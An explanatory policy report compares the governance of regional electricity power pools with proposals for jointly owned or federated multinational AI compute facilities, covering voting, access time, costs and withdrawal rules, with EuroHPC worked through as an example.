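# Governing a shared multinational AI compute facility: lessons from regional power pools

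## What power pools are, and what a shared AI compute facility would be

A power pool is an arrangement in which separate electricity systems, often in different countries, share generation or reserves, or trade power, under common rules. The first dates from 1927, when three utilities in the eastern United States began cooperating to save money. Pools have since spread to southern and western Africa, Central America and the Nordic countries, with very uneven results. An AI compute facility is a data centre filled with the specialised chips that companies and researchers use to build and run artificial intelligence models. Several groups have proposed that countries jointly own such facilities, or at least share their use. Power pools provide one of the longest records of states sharing expensive machinery that each would rather control itself.

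States have mostly been slow to share electricity. Oseni and Pollitt (2014), in *Institutional arrangements for the promotion of regional integration of electricity markets*, put world exports of electricity at around 3 per cent of production, against about 64 per cent for oil and 31 per cent for gas. A government that lets its own plants close and buys from a neighbour has to trust that neighbour to keep supplying it when power is short.

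### What members get from a pool

The clearest gain from a power pool is trade in surplus power. Southern Africa has large rivers in the north, at Inga in the Democratic Republic of Congo and Cahora Bassa in Mozambique, and cheap coal in the south. O'Leary, Charpentier and Minogue (1998) traced the region's electricity trade to that difference in *Promoting Regional Power Trade*, a World Bank note, with the Kariba dam on the Zambia–Zimbabwe border acting as a buffer between the two. Hydropower can replace coal when the rivers run high, and coal plants can supply some of the other countries' power during a drought.

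Members also save on reserves, the spare capacity kept ready in case a plant fails. Suppose four neighbouring utilities each have a largest generating unit of 500 megawatts. On its own, each must keep another 500 megawatts ready, or 2,000 in all. If lines connect them and two big units seldom fail in the same hour, the four can hold 500 megawatts between them, or 125 each. Grid United's (2024) primer on energy markets describes this as the way American utilities escaped the cost of backing up ever larger plants. The saving lasts only while every member holds its 125 megawatts, so pools write down a reserve obligation, the spare capacity each member must hold so that the pool survives the loss of a large plant.

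Joint planning is the third gain and the hardest for members to achieve. A study for the southern African governments in 1990–92 compared a jointly planned system with one in which every country aimed at self-sufficiency. O'Leary and colleagues report that the joint plan was US$785 million, or 20 per cent, cheaper over 1995–2010, even though the study left out the expansion plans of South Africa and the Democratic Republic of Congo. But the regional pool's plan is only indicative, so no member has to build what it recommends. Consultants are now extending that plan to 2045, and according to the pool's quarterly report (SAPP, 2026), they have had to compare it with the national plans of South Africa, Zambia and Zimbabwe to find where they differ.

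### Who decides which plant runs

Power plants have to generate electricity at the moment customers use it, so somebody must decide, hour by hour and then minute by minute, which plants run and whose demand the grid serves. This decision is called dispatch, and power pools differ mainly in who makes it. In a tight pool, one operator dispatches all the members' plants. In a loose pool, each member runs its own plants and trades the surplus, often under long-term contracts between two parties. Members of a loose pool can still share a good deal. O'Leary and colleagues list live data on generation and demand, emergency procedures and common technical standards.

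A system operator balances a grid and can issue binding orders in an emergency. Some own the high-voltage lines they manage. Others, which Americans call independent system operators, manage lines that belong to other companies. Oseni and Pollitt think the independent kind suits cross-border pooling better, because no country has to sell or merge its grid before the operator can start work.

Contracts inside a pool also differ in whether the supply is firm, meaning the seller guarantees it, or non-firm, meaning the seller can cut it when it runs short. The difference matters a lot to a small country. In early 2026, by SAPP's figures, Lesotho had 78 megawatts of its own available at peak, against demand of up to 157, and held 130 megawatts of firm imports to cover the gap. Eswatini had 60 megawatts of its own and 100 of firm imports against a possible peak of 248, so it had to find up to 88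 elsewhere. Some members use the pool's short-term markets for that. Every pool also needs a rule for charging members for imbalances, because no member follows its schedule exactly. An imbalance is the difference between what a member was due to put in or take out and what it did.

### Five pools

Members of the Southern African Development Community (SADC) created the Southern African Power Pool (SAPP) in August 1995 by signing a memorandum of understanding. Twelve countries take part through their electricity companies. At first only national utilities could be full members, but SAPP now lists 22 companies, including private traders. SADC's energy ministers decide major policy questions. The utilities' chief executives sit on an executive committee, with a management committee below it, and a coordination centre in Harare handles the joint work.

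SAPP is a loose pool, which its founders built on "agreements rather than on law", as O'Leary and colleagues put it. Thirty years later, the French Treasury's *Le Southern Africa Power Pool (SAPP)* (Direction générale du Trésor, 2025) still found that it lacked binding powers. South Africa supplies about 60 of the 73 gigawatts of capacity connected to the pool. Most trade runs through bilateral contracts, though SAPP has also opened competitive markets one at a time since 2001. Those markets traded 332.7 gigawatt-hours between January and March 2026, 42 per cent more than a year before. That averages roughly 154 megawatts, in a region whose national demand peaks add up to nearly 34,000 megawatts. In March 2026 Malawi, a founding member, was still waiting for a line to the shared grid, which its government expected by the end of the year.

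The West African Power Pool (WAPP) took longer to set up. The heads of state of ECOWAS, the West African economic community, decided to create it in December 1999 and adopted its articles of agreement in January 2006, according to ECOWAS's *The West African Power Pool (WAPP)*. Thirteen utilities signed its convention that July. It now has 60 member utilities. Their heads meet as a General Assembly, which is WAPP's supreme body according to ECOWAS's *The 21st General Assembly of the West African Power Pool*. Below it are an executive board, which sets standards and the penalties for breaking them, and a secretariat based in Benin.

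Oseni and Pollitt attribute WAPP's slow start to a lack of electricity to trade. SAPP began with 48,461 megawatts of plant, most of it South African, while WAPP began with 9,705 megawatts and had members that could not meet demand at home. In 2014 the plan was to have a regional market by 2015. The first phase, covering bilateral deals between neighbours, opened in June 2018, and a coordination centre followed in November 2023, according to ECOWAS's *WAPP Celebrates the 20th Anniversary of the Signing of Its Convention*. The pool's secretary-general gave 2027 as the target for a competitive market, according to *West African nations aim to create regional electricity market by 2027* (2026), a report in the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman. Trade stands at 9.5 terawatt-hours, worth nearly $1 billion, under 25 bilateral contracts.

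Central America's regional market, known by its Spanish initials as MER, rests on firmer law. Costa Rica, El Salvador, Guatemala, Honduras, Nicaragua and Panama signed a treaty in 1996 and laid a seventh market over their six national ones. It has separate bodies for separate jobs:

- CRIE, the regulator, dates from 2002. Each country's national regulator supplies one commissioner, and the presidency rotates.
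- EOR, the regional operator, coordinates cross-border dispatch through the six national system operators and settles the accounts.
- EPR, the line owner, holds the 1,800-kilometre line that joins the six grids. Public utilities and transmission companies of the member states own 75 per cent of it and private investors the rest.

The pool makes proposals and the regulator rules on them. Castalia's *International Experience with Cross-border Power Trading* (2009) presented this procedure as a model for southern Africa, where talks on transmission prices had reached an impasse. The procedure had not yet produced much trade, though, and up to 2009 cross-border exchange had never reached 5 per cent of consumption in the pool's own region. That figure is old and predates the line, which was finished only in 2013.

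The Nordic market grew out of Nord Pool, a joint power exchange that Norway and Sweden opened in 1996 and that Finland and Denmark had joined by 2000. Nord Pool runs the auctions, while each country keeps its own system operator, which owns and balances the main national grid. The stock-exchange company Euronext has held a majority of Nord Pool since 2020. Oseni and Pollitt call the Nordic market arguably the most successful international power market in the world, and SAPP's founders took the Nordic pool as one of their models.

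PJM, named for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Maryland, grew out of the 1927 pool. It became an independent organisation in 1997, and by 2012 it covered 13 states and the District of Columbia, with about 61 million people and 183 gigawatts of generating capacity. It is the only tight pool of the five. One control centre dispatches the system and runs the markets. PJM is a not-for-profit owned by its member companies, but its ten board members must have no continuing ties to firms in the market. A members' committee advises the board. Unlike the international pools, PJM has operated under a single federal government with authority over all its members.

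### Who owns the plant, the line and the control room

PJM dispatches power stations that it does not own, so one party can own a plant while another controls it. The pools contain three forms of ownership, which place very different demands on governments.

Most pooled plants belong to one country's utility or to a private company. Eskom in South Africa and ZESCO in Zambia, for example, each own their stations. The pool adds only rules for trade and mutual help, so a member that quarrels with the others still has its plants.

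Single plants owned by several countries are rarer. The Zambezi River Authority, a joint venture of Zambia and Zimbabwe, has been trying for years to get a 2,400-megawatt hydroelectric plant built at Batoka Gorge, on their shared river. Work was due to start in 2020. In mid-2025, after the pandemic and difficulty raising some $5 billion, the French Treasury reported that the two countries were about to look for builders again. At Kariba, where the dam has stood since the 1950s, the countries jointly own only the dam and reservoir, and each has its own power station on its own bank. Castalia thought marginal improvements in regulation might be enough to secure a two-party deal, whereas big projects with many owners would probably need more government intervention.

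In the remaining form, countries share a transmission line or an operator but keep their own power plants. EPR is the clearest case. Another is Transco CLSG in West Africa, which owns the line linking Côte d'Ivoire, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Guinea. PJM also belongs here, although its members jointly own the control room rather than the wires.

### What states would share if they shared compute

AI compute means the specialised chips used to train and run AI models, and the data centres that house them. A training run builds a model in one large job that can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. Inference is the later use of that model to answer questions or carry out tasks. It consists of many small jobs, and demand for it rises and falls over its users' day, much as household demand for electricity does. A training run is more like a smelter, a single very large customer that needs its whole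 supply at once.

AI chips are concentrated in a few countries. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), found that the United States hosted about three quarters of the computing performance in their dataset of some 500 machines as of March 2025, with China second at 15 per cent. The dataset covered only a fraction of the world's AI chips, so these shares are rough. A compute pool this concentrated would have a precedent in SAPP, where South Africa's share of connected capacity is even higher.

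The three forms of ownership apply fairly directly to shared computing. A joint facility is one computing site or project that several states own and govern together, like the plant planned at Batoka Gorge. The country where it stands is the host state. In a federation, each country owns its own computing site, and common access rules link them, as in a pool of national power stations. EuroHPC, the European Union's supercomputing partnership, comes close to this. States could also set up a common office that allots time on machines it does not own, as a counterpart of PJM. Any of these could be tight or loose. For example, partners in a joint facility might hand all scheduling to one operator, or divide the machine and each run their own part.

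A member might own particular chips, which it could try to take home if the facility broke up. More often, proposals would give it access time, an entitlement to use the shared computer, measured in chip-hours or as a share of capacity. For example, a member with a tenth of a 10,000-chip site is due 8.76 million chip-hours a year. It could use 1,000 chips all year or the entire machine for 36.5 days. A laboratory running many small experiments would want the 1,000 chips, and a state hoping to train a large model would want the whole machine. An access rule that fixes only the total leaves open the more contentious questions of how many chips a member can use at once, and when.

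The members might instead share the models. Training a model produces a file of numbers, called its weights, which anyone who has it can easily copy. A state with a copy and enough chips of its own can keep using the model after leaving the partnership, and the operator of the shared site cannot shut it off.

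## The case for one jointly owned facility, for frontier models or for safety research

Some advocates of shared compute want states to build a single institution with its own chips, staff and management. Some of them want it to train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. Others want it to do only AI safety research and publish the results. Both groups usually cite CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva.

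### CERN as a precedent

European governments founded CERN in 1954 under the auspices of UNESCO, the United Nations' science and culture agency. According to Chatham House, a London think tank, CERN has mainly provided research equipment that would otherwise be prohibitively expensive, above all the Large Hadron Collider. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* lists other features that appeal to AI planners. Each member appoints one scientific and one political delegate to the governing body. A treaty secures the funding, so projects can outlast several governments. People and machines are in one place, and scientists from the member states work there for a time before going home.

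*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) extends the financial argument to AI. If frontier computing costs too much for most countries, they could share the cost of one large cluster. An international project might also seem more legitimate than one run by a company or a single government, especially if it had democratically accountable members from every region. However, the paper notes that several separate efforts might innovate faster than one. In 2024, Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, proposed a European AI research council that would pool resources "similar to the approach taken with CERN".

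The comparison with CERN is weakest on what the facility produces. CERN publishes its physics, so a member that left with a copy of the data would gain little advantage over anyone else. A copy of a frontier model's weights could be worth billions to a departing member, or be dangerous in its hands.

### Dependency or weakness

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest recent case for countries to build frontier models together. Twenty-nine researchers and policy specialists, including the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, wrote it for what they call bridge powers, countries that have researchers, data and some computing infrastructure but lack the scale to keep up with the leading developers alone.

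They argue that a bridge power has to choose between dependency and weakness. If it adopts American or Chinese systems, the supplier's government could copy its sensitive data, hold back the best models, or degrade or cut off the service. Public services would be especially exposed, because citizens cannot opt out of the tax office the way a company can change its AI supplier. If the country limits its use of foreign AI instead, the frontier states may pull far ahead of it in productivity, science and military power. Lesotho faces a similar choice with electricity, since it must import about half its peak supply or go without.

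Abecassis and colleagues reject two cheaper alternatives. Governments could each back a national champion, but these would duplicate one another's infrastructure and still trail the leaders. Governments could also use open models, whose developers publish the weights. Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to press developers to stop publishing once models become dangerous enough, which would widen the gap. That had not yet happened a year later. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the best open model was six to seven months behind the closed ones in cyber capabilities, where security agencies have an obvious reason to object. A country content to be half a year behind can therefore still rely cheaply on open models. Abecassis and colleagues argue that even a short lag becomes serious if the leading models start to speed up AI research itself.

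### Why pool the cost of training

The economic case for a shared facility is stronger for training models than for running them. The cost of inference rises with the number of users, so each country can pay for its own, but training costs the same whether ten million people or a billion use the result. Ten equal partners in a $6.6 billion training run would pay $660 million each, and all of them could use the finished model at the same time. In this respect a model is better suited to sharing than a power station, because each unit of electricity can serve only one customer.

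Abecassis and colleagues put the gap in computing power at its starkest in October 2025. They measure it in H100-equivalents, after a widely used Nvidia chip:

- United States: 1,079,000
- China: 231,000
- The G7 countries without the United States: 79,000

Those six countries together had about 7 per cent of the American total. The database is incomplete, so the ratio is more useful than the totals. For the next few years, the paper relies on planned European sites, including five with more than 100,000 chips each.

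They expect the leading training run to cost about $6.6 billion in 2028 and the leading cluster $20.6 billion. They extrapolate the first figure from $480 million for xAI's Grok-4 in 2025, excluding staff, multiplied by 2.4 a year, the trend from 2016 to 2024. They extrapolate the second from a $3 billion cluster, multiplied by 1.9 a year. A leading laboratory may carry out several such projects a year, so neither figure is an annual budget. They warn that their method has significant limitations, and they quote other forecasters who expect clusters costing hundreds of billions of dollars by 2028.

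The evidence for pooling talent is weaker. The paper reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That count includes researchers born in those countries who now work in California. It identifies people a partnership might try to "call home", but gives little indication of how many would come.

The partnership would also still need American chips. Abecassis and colleagues concede in their notes that reducing this dependency would take a parallel investment in semiconductors. Members would own their models and data centres, but the United States could still refuse to sell them the next generation of hardware. This is better than renting everything, but it falls well short of the independence that the argument about dependency seems to require.

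They suggest a few core facilities, fewer than the participating states, so that enough good researchers work together. States would oversee the institution and appoint its leaders, who would run it without having to seek consensus on each decision.

### A European plan with a budget

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has developed a more detailed version. The proposed institution would be European, though the UK, Switzerland and Canada could be founding members. *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost at €30–35 billion over three years, with an itemised estimate of €31.5 billion.

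| Item | Cost (€ billion) |
|---|---|
| 200,000 Nvidia GB200 "superchips", with two AI chips in each | 13 |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | 6.5 |
| Links between the chips | 5 |
| 3,000 staff, at an average of €500,000 a year | 4.5 |
| Energy | 1.5 |
| Other operations | 1 |

The computing equipment would need about 470 megawatts, three times Lesotho's peak demand.

Juijn and colleagues want one site for researchers and between one and five campuses for the machines. Chips in a large training run exchange data constantly, so scattering them across a continent slows the run. Juijn and colleagues expect each government to press for a share anyway, and they blame such compromises for the weak results of earlier European spending. They also argue that the plan depends on size, because in a market where most customers choose the best model, a half-funded project might produce something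 hardly anyone uses, wasting the money. If the project failed, Europe could still rent out the machines.

They would run three to ten research programmes on neglected approaches to trustworthy AI, such as systems with mathematical guarantees on their behaviour, rather than try to copy the American companies. Management would divide the compute among the programmes. The work would also include large conventional models, partly to earn money and partly to give staff experience of big projects.

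The aim was to match the leading companies' infrastructure by 2026, which has not happened. European countries have instead agreed on a joint European Future AI Lab, a public-private venture due to start work in the second quarter of 2027. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* put its initial funding at over €1 billion, about 3 per cent of the budget the think tank proposed. The think tank has also suggested that RAISE, the European Union's initiative on AI in science, could become the proposed facility's research hub, though Centre for Future Generations staff added the condition that the EU design it properly.

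### MAGIC and the idea of a monopoly

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) went much further in an earlier proposal, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, which would make one secure facility the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Signatory states would ban training runs above a set size everywhere else and have cloud companies enforce the ban. *Taking control* (2023) made the same recommendation, with a global cap on compute to protect the project from a race.

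MAGIC was to be a monopoly so that it could stop building whenever its researchers could not show that the next model was safe, without having to keep pace with competitors. Its members would share the benefits, starting with scientific results. The proposal suggested a neutral site such as Singapore. It also allowed for a variant with fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, and for a "compute bank" that researchers elsewhere could use remotely.

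Hausenloy and colleagues left the politics of the ban to others. Their suggested threshold of 10^24 operations also looks very low now. It is a tenth of what Juijn and colleagues later estimated for GPT-4, which was already on sale when the proposal came out. A ban at that level would now cover a great deal of ordinary commercial AI.

### Pooling only the safety research

A safety laboratory would need less from its members. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho and colleagues (2023) sketched one called the AI Safety Project. Like CERN, it would be a large collaboration with its own engineers and "significant compute". It would study companies' frontier models under agreements with the developers rather than train its own to compete with them. Ho and colleagues expected the United States, Britain, AI companies and civil society groups to start it and other countries to join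 later.

The argument for pooling is that safety research is a public good. If one laboratory finds a way to make models more reliable, everyone can use it, including competitors who paid nothing, so each laboratory has reason to spend too little on such research. The Project would publish its safety findings. To give countries a reason to join, it could reserve other commercially valuable inventions for its members or license them to members cheaply.

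Ho and colleagues identified two difficulties. The Project could draw safety researchers away from the companies that have the most advanced models, where their expertise might be more useful, though joint appointments would help. The Project would also have to persuade companies to let outsiders study their models, their most valuable property. Some work, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities, needs only the access a paying customer has. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, needs the weights, though perhaps not those of the newest model. Ho and colleagues concluded that it "remains to be seen" whether a joint project would beat research inside the companies.

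In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, proposes a joint project that covers both safety research and building frontier models. Companies and governments would first design secure chips and data centres. They would then work on safety together, testing one another's models and giving outside interpretability researchers secure access to the most advanced ones. After that, they would combine their resources to build systems well beyond human ability, and finally distribute the benefits. Brundage puts security first because a joint project without it would mostly be a convenient target for theft. The steps would overlap in practice.

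The Brundage plan also explains better than the others how to begin. One company might commit 1 per cent of its compute, a second might match it, and the first might then raise its commitment to 3 per cent. Pledges could take effect only once enough others had signed. Nobody would have to hand over a large asset at the start and hope the others followed.

More recent plans mostly put safety work in institutions that also build models. The Centre for Future Generations' plan makes trustworthy AI the main mission, and Abecassis and colleagues treat responsible development partly as a way to recruit. Combining the two lets safety researchers study frontier models without negotiating for access. It also means a country that wants only the safety research has to help pay for the rest.

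### Would the money buy enough?

How far the money would go depends on the size of the training run. A coalition could start with a much smaller cluster than the one OpenAI and Microsoft were reportedly planning for 2028–2030. Juijn and colleagues thought that cluster could probably handle runs of 10^29 operations or more, at least 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's.

A training run of 10^26 operations, ten times the size of GPT-4's, would take about 69 million chip-hours on H100s. This assumes that each chip can do about 10^15 operations a second and that a large run might achieve 40 per cent of that. The 79,000 H100-equivalents in the Blueprint's G7 figure could finish the run in 37 days if they were all in one place and did nothing else. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, it would cost around $210 million, far below the $6.6 billion projected for 2028. Even the European Future AI Lab might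 manage it. If €1 billion bought computing at the same all-in price as the think tank's budget, the lab would have some 6,300 superchips, and the run would occupy all of them for roughly three months.

So a coalition could afford a training run of this size, but staying at the frontier would be much harder. A run of 10^29 operations would take the same 79,000 chips about a century. Abecassis and colleagues also count repeated runs, experiments and failed approaches in the cost of staying competitive. A coalition that budgeted only for the final run would get one decent model, which would then become outdated.

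Competitors are also buying chips very quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, a type of specialised chip, at 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The think tank's 400,000 chips would amount to roughly half of that. Epoch AI also found that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5 times a year, so a cluster of fixed size would shrink to about a sixth of its current size relative to those sales in two years. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), the follow-up to the think tank's first report, gives AI chips an average life of four years and accepts that €35 billion would not sustain the institution indefinitely.

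Renting compute could fill some of the gap. Epoch AI estimates that the best-funded frontier developers together still use less than half of the world's AI compute, but much of the rest belongs to American cloud companies. Abecassis and colleagues accept renting only as a way to start, because it recreates the dependency that the partnership is meant to end.

Better algorithms would let the partnership do more with the same chips. Abecassis and colleagues cite DeepSeek, a Chinese company, and Mistral, a French one, whose models came fairly close to the leaders' for less money, and a well-staffed partnership might do the same. But the leading companies keep their best methods secret, so the partnership would have to rediscover them with far fewer chips for experiments.

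A shared facility looks more affordable for safety research than for frontier models. Testing other people's models does not require training one, and some interpretability work can use older models. The need for compute could still grow, since Juijn and colleagues think further progress in interpretability will take a lot of it, and Brundage proposes running large numbers of AI systems as safety researchers. Money is probably a smaller obstacle for a safety laboratory than getting companies to share their models.

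### Votes, machine time, dues and exit

The proposals contain much more about why states should build a joint facility than about how they would run it. Only the think tank's plan includes anything like a constitution.

| Proposal | Voting | Allocation | Payment | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abecassis and colleagues | No rule; states oversee autonomous managers | Access in line with contribution; no schedule for the machines | Money, chips, data or staff; no formula | No terms |
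| Petropoulos and colleagues | Partly weighted by investment; weighted supermajority for major decisions | Managers divide compute among research programmes | EU, member states and companies; later, licences and rented-out capacity | Suspension and expulsion; no terms for leaving by choice |
| Hausenloy and colleagues | No rule | Reserved for the consortium's own research | "Collectively supported"; no formula | No terms; export controls on states that break the ban |
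| Ho and colleagues | No rule | Reserved for the Project's own research | Collective contributions; no formula | No terms |
| Brundage | Open; wider consent for riskier decisions, some by randomly chosen people | Possibly separate chips for each company at first, joint runs later | Members raise their share of compute in turn | Asks how to wind the project down; no answer |

Petropoulos and colleagues would give each state one seat on a governing board, which would appoint the director and set strategy but not run daily operations. Weighting votes partly by investment would reward large contributors, but it could also let one of them block the rest. If votes were allocated entirely by investment and major decisions needed a two-thirds majority, a state that contributed 34 per cent could veto any of them. Petropoulos and colleagues leave the threshold to the founders and suggest that a European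 Commission representative break ties. That could be awkward for Britain, Switzerland and Canada, whose governments the Commission does not represent.

Brundage points out that a member with its own secret AI project could use its vote to slow the joint one while it caught up, a problem the others do not discuss. Random selection is meant to bring in some decision-makers with no such interest. Brundage also sees a precedent in electricity, where governments have accepted that utilities tend towards monopoly and have required them to provide wide access.

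Abecassis and colleagues say that members could contribute in kind and receive access and licensing rights in proportion, on the CERN model. They do not say how to value a country's data or researchers against another country's chips. The think tank's researchers would let host countries pay for their own infrastructure. They also want smaller members to benefit from the returns, and Reddel and Pataki's *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* describes a shareholder system that pays dividends from commercial models. A dividend would not give a member computing time during a crisis. None of the five proposals gives a member a fixed number of chip-hours, or a place in the queue when two large jobs compete.

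Withdrawal is the least developed subject. According to Petropoulos and colleagues, members of the original CERN commit to fund it for at least seven years and are then, in theory, free to leave. Under their proposal for an AI equivalent, the institution could suspend a member's votes, restrict its access to sensitive technology or, for something like an unauthorised transfer, expel it. A departing member's access to the institution's models would depend on how they had been released. The institution would publish the weights of its early models, so the member would keep any already released. It would license the weights of riskier models to approved companies, and the contracts would determine whether the departing country's firms could keep using them. The most dangerous models would run only on the institution's own machines, so a country that had built public services on one could lose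 access to it as soon as it left.

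## The case for linking national facilities

States could form a federation and trade access to the machines they already own, much as members of a loose power pool trade surplus electricity, instead of building one machine together. If the arrangement broke down, every member would still have its hardware. Governments also find it easier to pay for a data centre at home than for one abroad.

In *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, members of the Blueprint team argue that governments outside the United States and China are already building much of the computing power a shared project would need. Their examples include the German supercomputer JUPITER, which has 24,000 AI chips, the French machine Alice Recoque, and the EU's planned AI gigafactories, which would be several times larger than JUPITER. For them, the open question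 is whether countries will use these machines together or separately. The Blueprint favours a few core facilities, so its team treats national sites more as contributions to a joint project than as a substitute for one.

### Training one model at several sites

Federation is technically easy when each job fits on one machine. A researcher in Lisbon needs only an account on a computer in Germany. Particle physicists have shared work among national computing centres this way for about two decades.

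Training a very large model is harder to spread across sites. Federated learning helps by reducing how much data the sites have to exchange. Each site trains its own copy of the model on its own data for a while, then sends the model changes to a coordinator. The coordinator averages the changes and sends the combined model back for another round. The raw data stays in the country that holds it, although an attacker can sometimes reconstruct parts of it from those changes.

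GENCI, France's national supercomputing agency, and the University of Bristol are collaborating on these methods. The Blueprint essay presents their work as proof that worries about sensitive data need not prevent cooperation. That seems too strong, since the essay describes what the collaboration will study and reports no results for a frontier-sized model. The essay's other example is the Trillion Parameter Consortium, which brings together supercomputing centres and laboratories from several countries, including the United States, to develop very large models for science.

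Without federated training, the largest single machine limits what a federation can train. The run of 10^26 operations in the previous section needed about 69 million chip-hours. If JUPITER's chips are about as fast as H100s, the run would occupy the whole machine for four months, and no one else could use it during that time.

### How EuroHPC shares a supercomputer

The European Union has run a partial federation since 2018 through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), a public body that the EU and European governments use to buy supercomputers together. Its basic rules come from the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021), which listed 29 member countries, the EU's 27 plus Iceland and Norway. Four more could join if they took part in certain EU funding programmes. All of EuroHPC JU's working machines were in the November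 2026 ranking of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, with JUPITER in the top ten, according to its *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). The Alice Recoque supercomputer, which the Blueprint team expected in 2026, should now arrive in 2027.

The rules depend on the type of machine. The EU's contribution sets its share of the computing time:

| Machine | Owner | EU pays at most | Maximum EU share of time |
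|---|---|---|---|
| High-end | EuroHPC | 50% of purchase and running costs | 50% |
| Mid-range | EuroHPC and the host states | 35% of purchase and running costs | 35% |
| Industrial-grade, mainly for companies | EuroHPC, alone or with a private consortium | 35% of purchase cost | 35% |

If the EU pays 40 per cent of the cost of buying and running a high-end machine, it gets 40 per cent of the computing time and the host state gets the rest. Several states can host a machine together, in which case they share the remaining cost and agree on how to divide the remaining time. A national computing centre in one of those states operates the machine. After at least five years, EuroHPC can transfer the machine to that centre, which then pays whatever it is still worth.

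Only the EU's share of the computing time works as a common pool. Researchers and companies in any member country can apply for it, even if their government owns no supercomputer. Independent reviewers judge the applications. Access is free for public bodies, companies doing EU-funded research, and small firms working on their own innovations. Most users have to publish what they learn. Companies with purely commercial jobs pay market prices, and EuroHPC can sell them no more than a fifth of the EU's time.

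In a power pool's terms, only a host's share is firm. The EU's computing time is not reserved by country, so users get only the hours awarded to their applications, but EuroHPC's governing board monitors use by country and can adjust the rules or offer extra training where users lag. A state that wants a guaranteed number of hours has to help pay for a particular machine.

The Council's 2021 regulation also contains something close to a system operator's emergency powers. EuroHPC's director must grant direct access when the EU requests it for health or climate emergencies, crisis management, or work the EU considers essential to its security and defence. The provision is in an article about the EU's own share of time, so it doesn't seem to apply to the host's share. The regulation originally said use of the machines should focus on civilian applications, but an amendment in January 2026 dropped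 that phrase.

Hosts then have to divide their own machine time among users. Lane, Mittal and Torres-Knoop (2026) work through this problem in *Allocating Access to Quantum Computing* for a small quantum computer that SURF, the Dutch research-computing cooperative, is hosting with EuroHPC and with Belgian and French partners. They identify the choices that the law leaves to the host, ask the host to state its values, and put the conflicts between those values to the people affected. To keep the exercise simple, they consider only SURF's values, so they do not address how partners from three countries would settle a disagreement.

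### Who can outvote whom

The EU, represented by the European Commission, always has half the votes on EuroHPC's governing board, and it must cast them as one block. How the states divide the other half depends on the decision:

- On general administration, each state has an equal vote, so Malta's counts as much as Germany's. A proposal needs the EU's support and at least half of the states' votes.
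- On choosing host sites, only EU members vote. A proposal needs the EU's support and that of 55 per cent of member states with 65 per cent of their population.
- On buying or disposing of a particular machine, states vote in proportion to what they contributed to it, and a proposal needs 75 per cent of all votes.

No proposal can pass without the Commission's support. Decisions about a particular machine also need the support of states that provided at least half of the national contributions to it. A state that provided more than half therefore has a veto, and a state that contributed nothing to the machine has no vote on it.

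Two other rules limit what the large contributors can do. A state that hosts a high-end or mid-range machine cannot compete to host one of the next generation until at least five years after its selection, which gives others a turn. Members can leave with six months' notice, but they still owe whatever EuroHPC approved before they gave notice. Countries that helped pay for the earliest machines under the 2018 rules and have since left keep their votes on those machines, which is more than any of the joint-facility proposals would give a departing state.

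### Gigafactories and the guaranteed purchase

The EU wants much larger sites for frontier AI but does not intend to pay half the cost of each one. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* defines an AI gigafactory as a facility that can handle a very large model from development to large-scale inference. Each site would have at least three to four times as many advanced chips as the EU's most powerful existing AI centres. A consortium, normally led by companies, builds and runs the site.

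The EU can pay up to 17 per cent of the capital cost of the computing equipment, or commit before construction to buy access time worth the same amount. One or more states must at least match the EU's contribution. The consortium covers the rest of the investment and all the running costs.

The EU and each state receive access time in direct proportion to their contributions. Each state's agreement with EuroHPC must specify its amount of time and a schedule for using it, which none of the five joint-facility proposals offered. The EU's share must include reserved capacity, with priority in the queue, for EU-funded research.

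If the EU pays towards the equipment, EuroHPC owns a corresponding share of it for at least five years. The consortium can then take over that share, and the EU receives the remaining value as more computing time. A guaranteed purchase must also last at least five years. In both cases, a substantial upgrade extends the period.

A gigafactory can span several countries, but one consortium must run it as a single technical system over very fast links, and at least one site must be gigafactory-sized on its own. Each host is severally liable to the EU, meaning it answers only for the EU money it received. If one host's project fails, the EU can seek repayment from that host but not from the others. This makes joining less risky for a cautious partner, but leaves the EU with the loss if a host cannot repay.

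The consortium manages the site, but a public governance body, made up of the Commission and the states that paid, must approve certain decisions in advance:

- access agreements with organisations from outside the EU that might threaten its security, autonomy or strategic interests
- changes of ownership or control, major refinancing, and moving critical assets out of the EU
- a significant change in the site's strategic purpose.

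Power pools seldom need governments to approve sales of stakes because most plants remain nationally owned. A gigafactory's main owners would be private companies, which could sell their stakes to an American or Chinese buyer. The Council's 2026 regulation lets the governments stop such a sale even though they have paid for less than half of the site.

### A site with €4 billion of computing equipment

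Suppose a gigafactory has €4 billion of computing equipment and 100,000 chips, the EU contributes the maximum, and the states match it exactly.

| Contributor | Contribution to equipment | Share of time | Equivalent in chips, all year |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | €680 million | 17% | 17,000 |
| States | €680 million | 17% | 17,000 |
| Consortium | €2,640 million, plus all running costs | 66% | 66,000 |

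If three states put in €400 million, €200 million and €80 million, they get 10, 5 and 2 per cent of the machine's time. The state with 2 per cent could use 2,000 chips all year or, if the schedule allowed, the whole machine for about a week. The EU's 17 per cent would amount to 62 days of the whole machine. A training run of 10^26 operations on H100-class chips would take 29 of those days if the EU could use them in one block, or more than five months if its share were spread evenly through the year.

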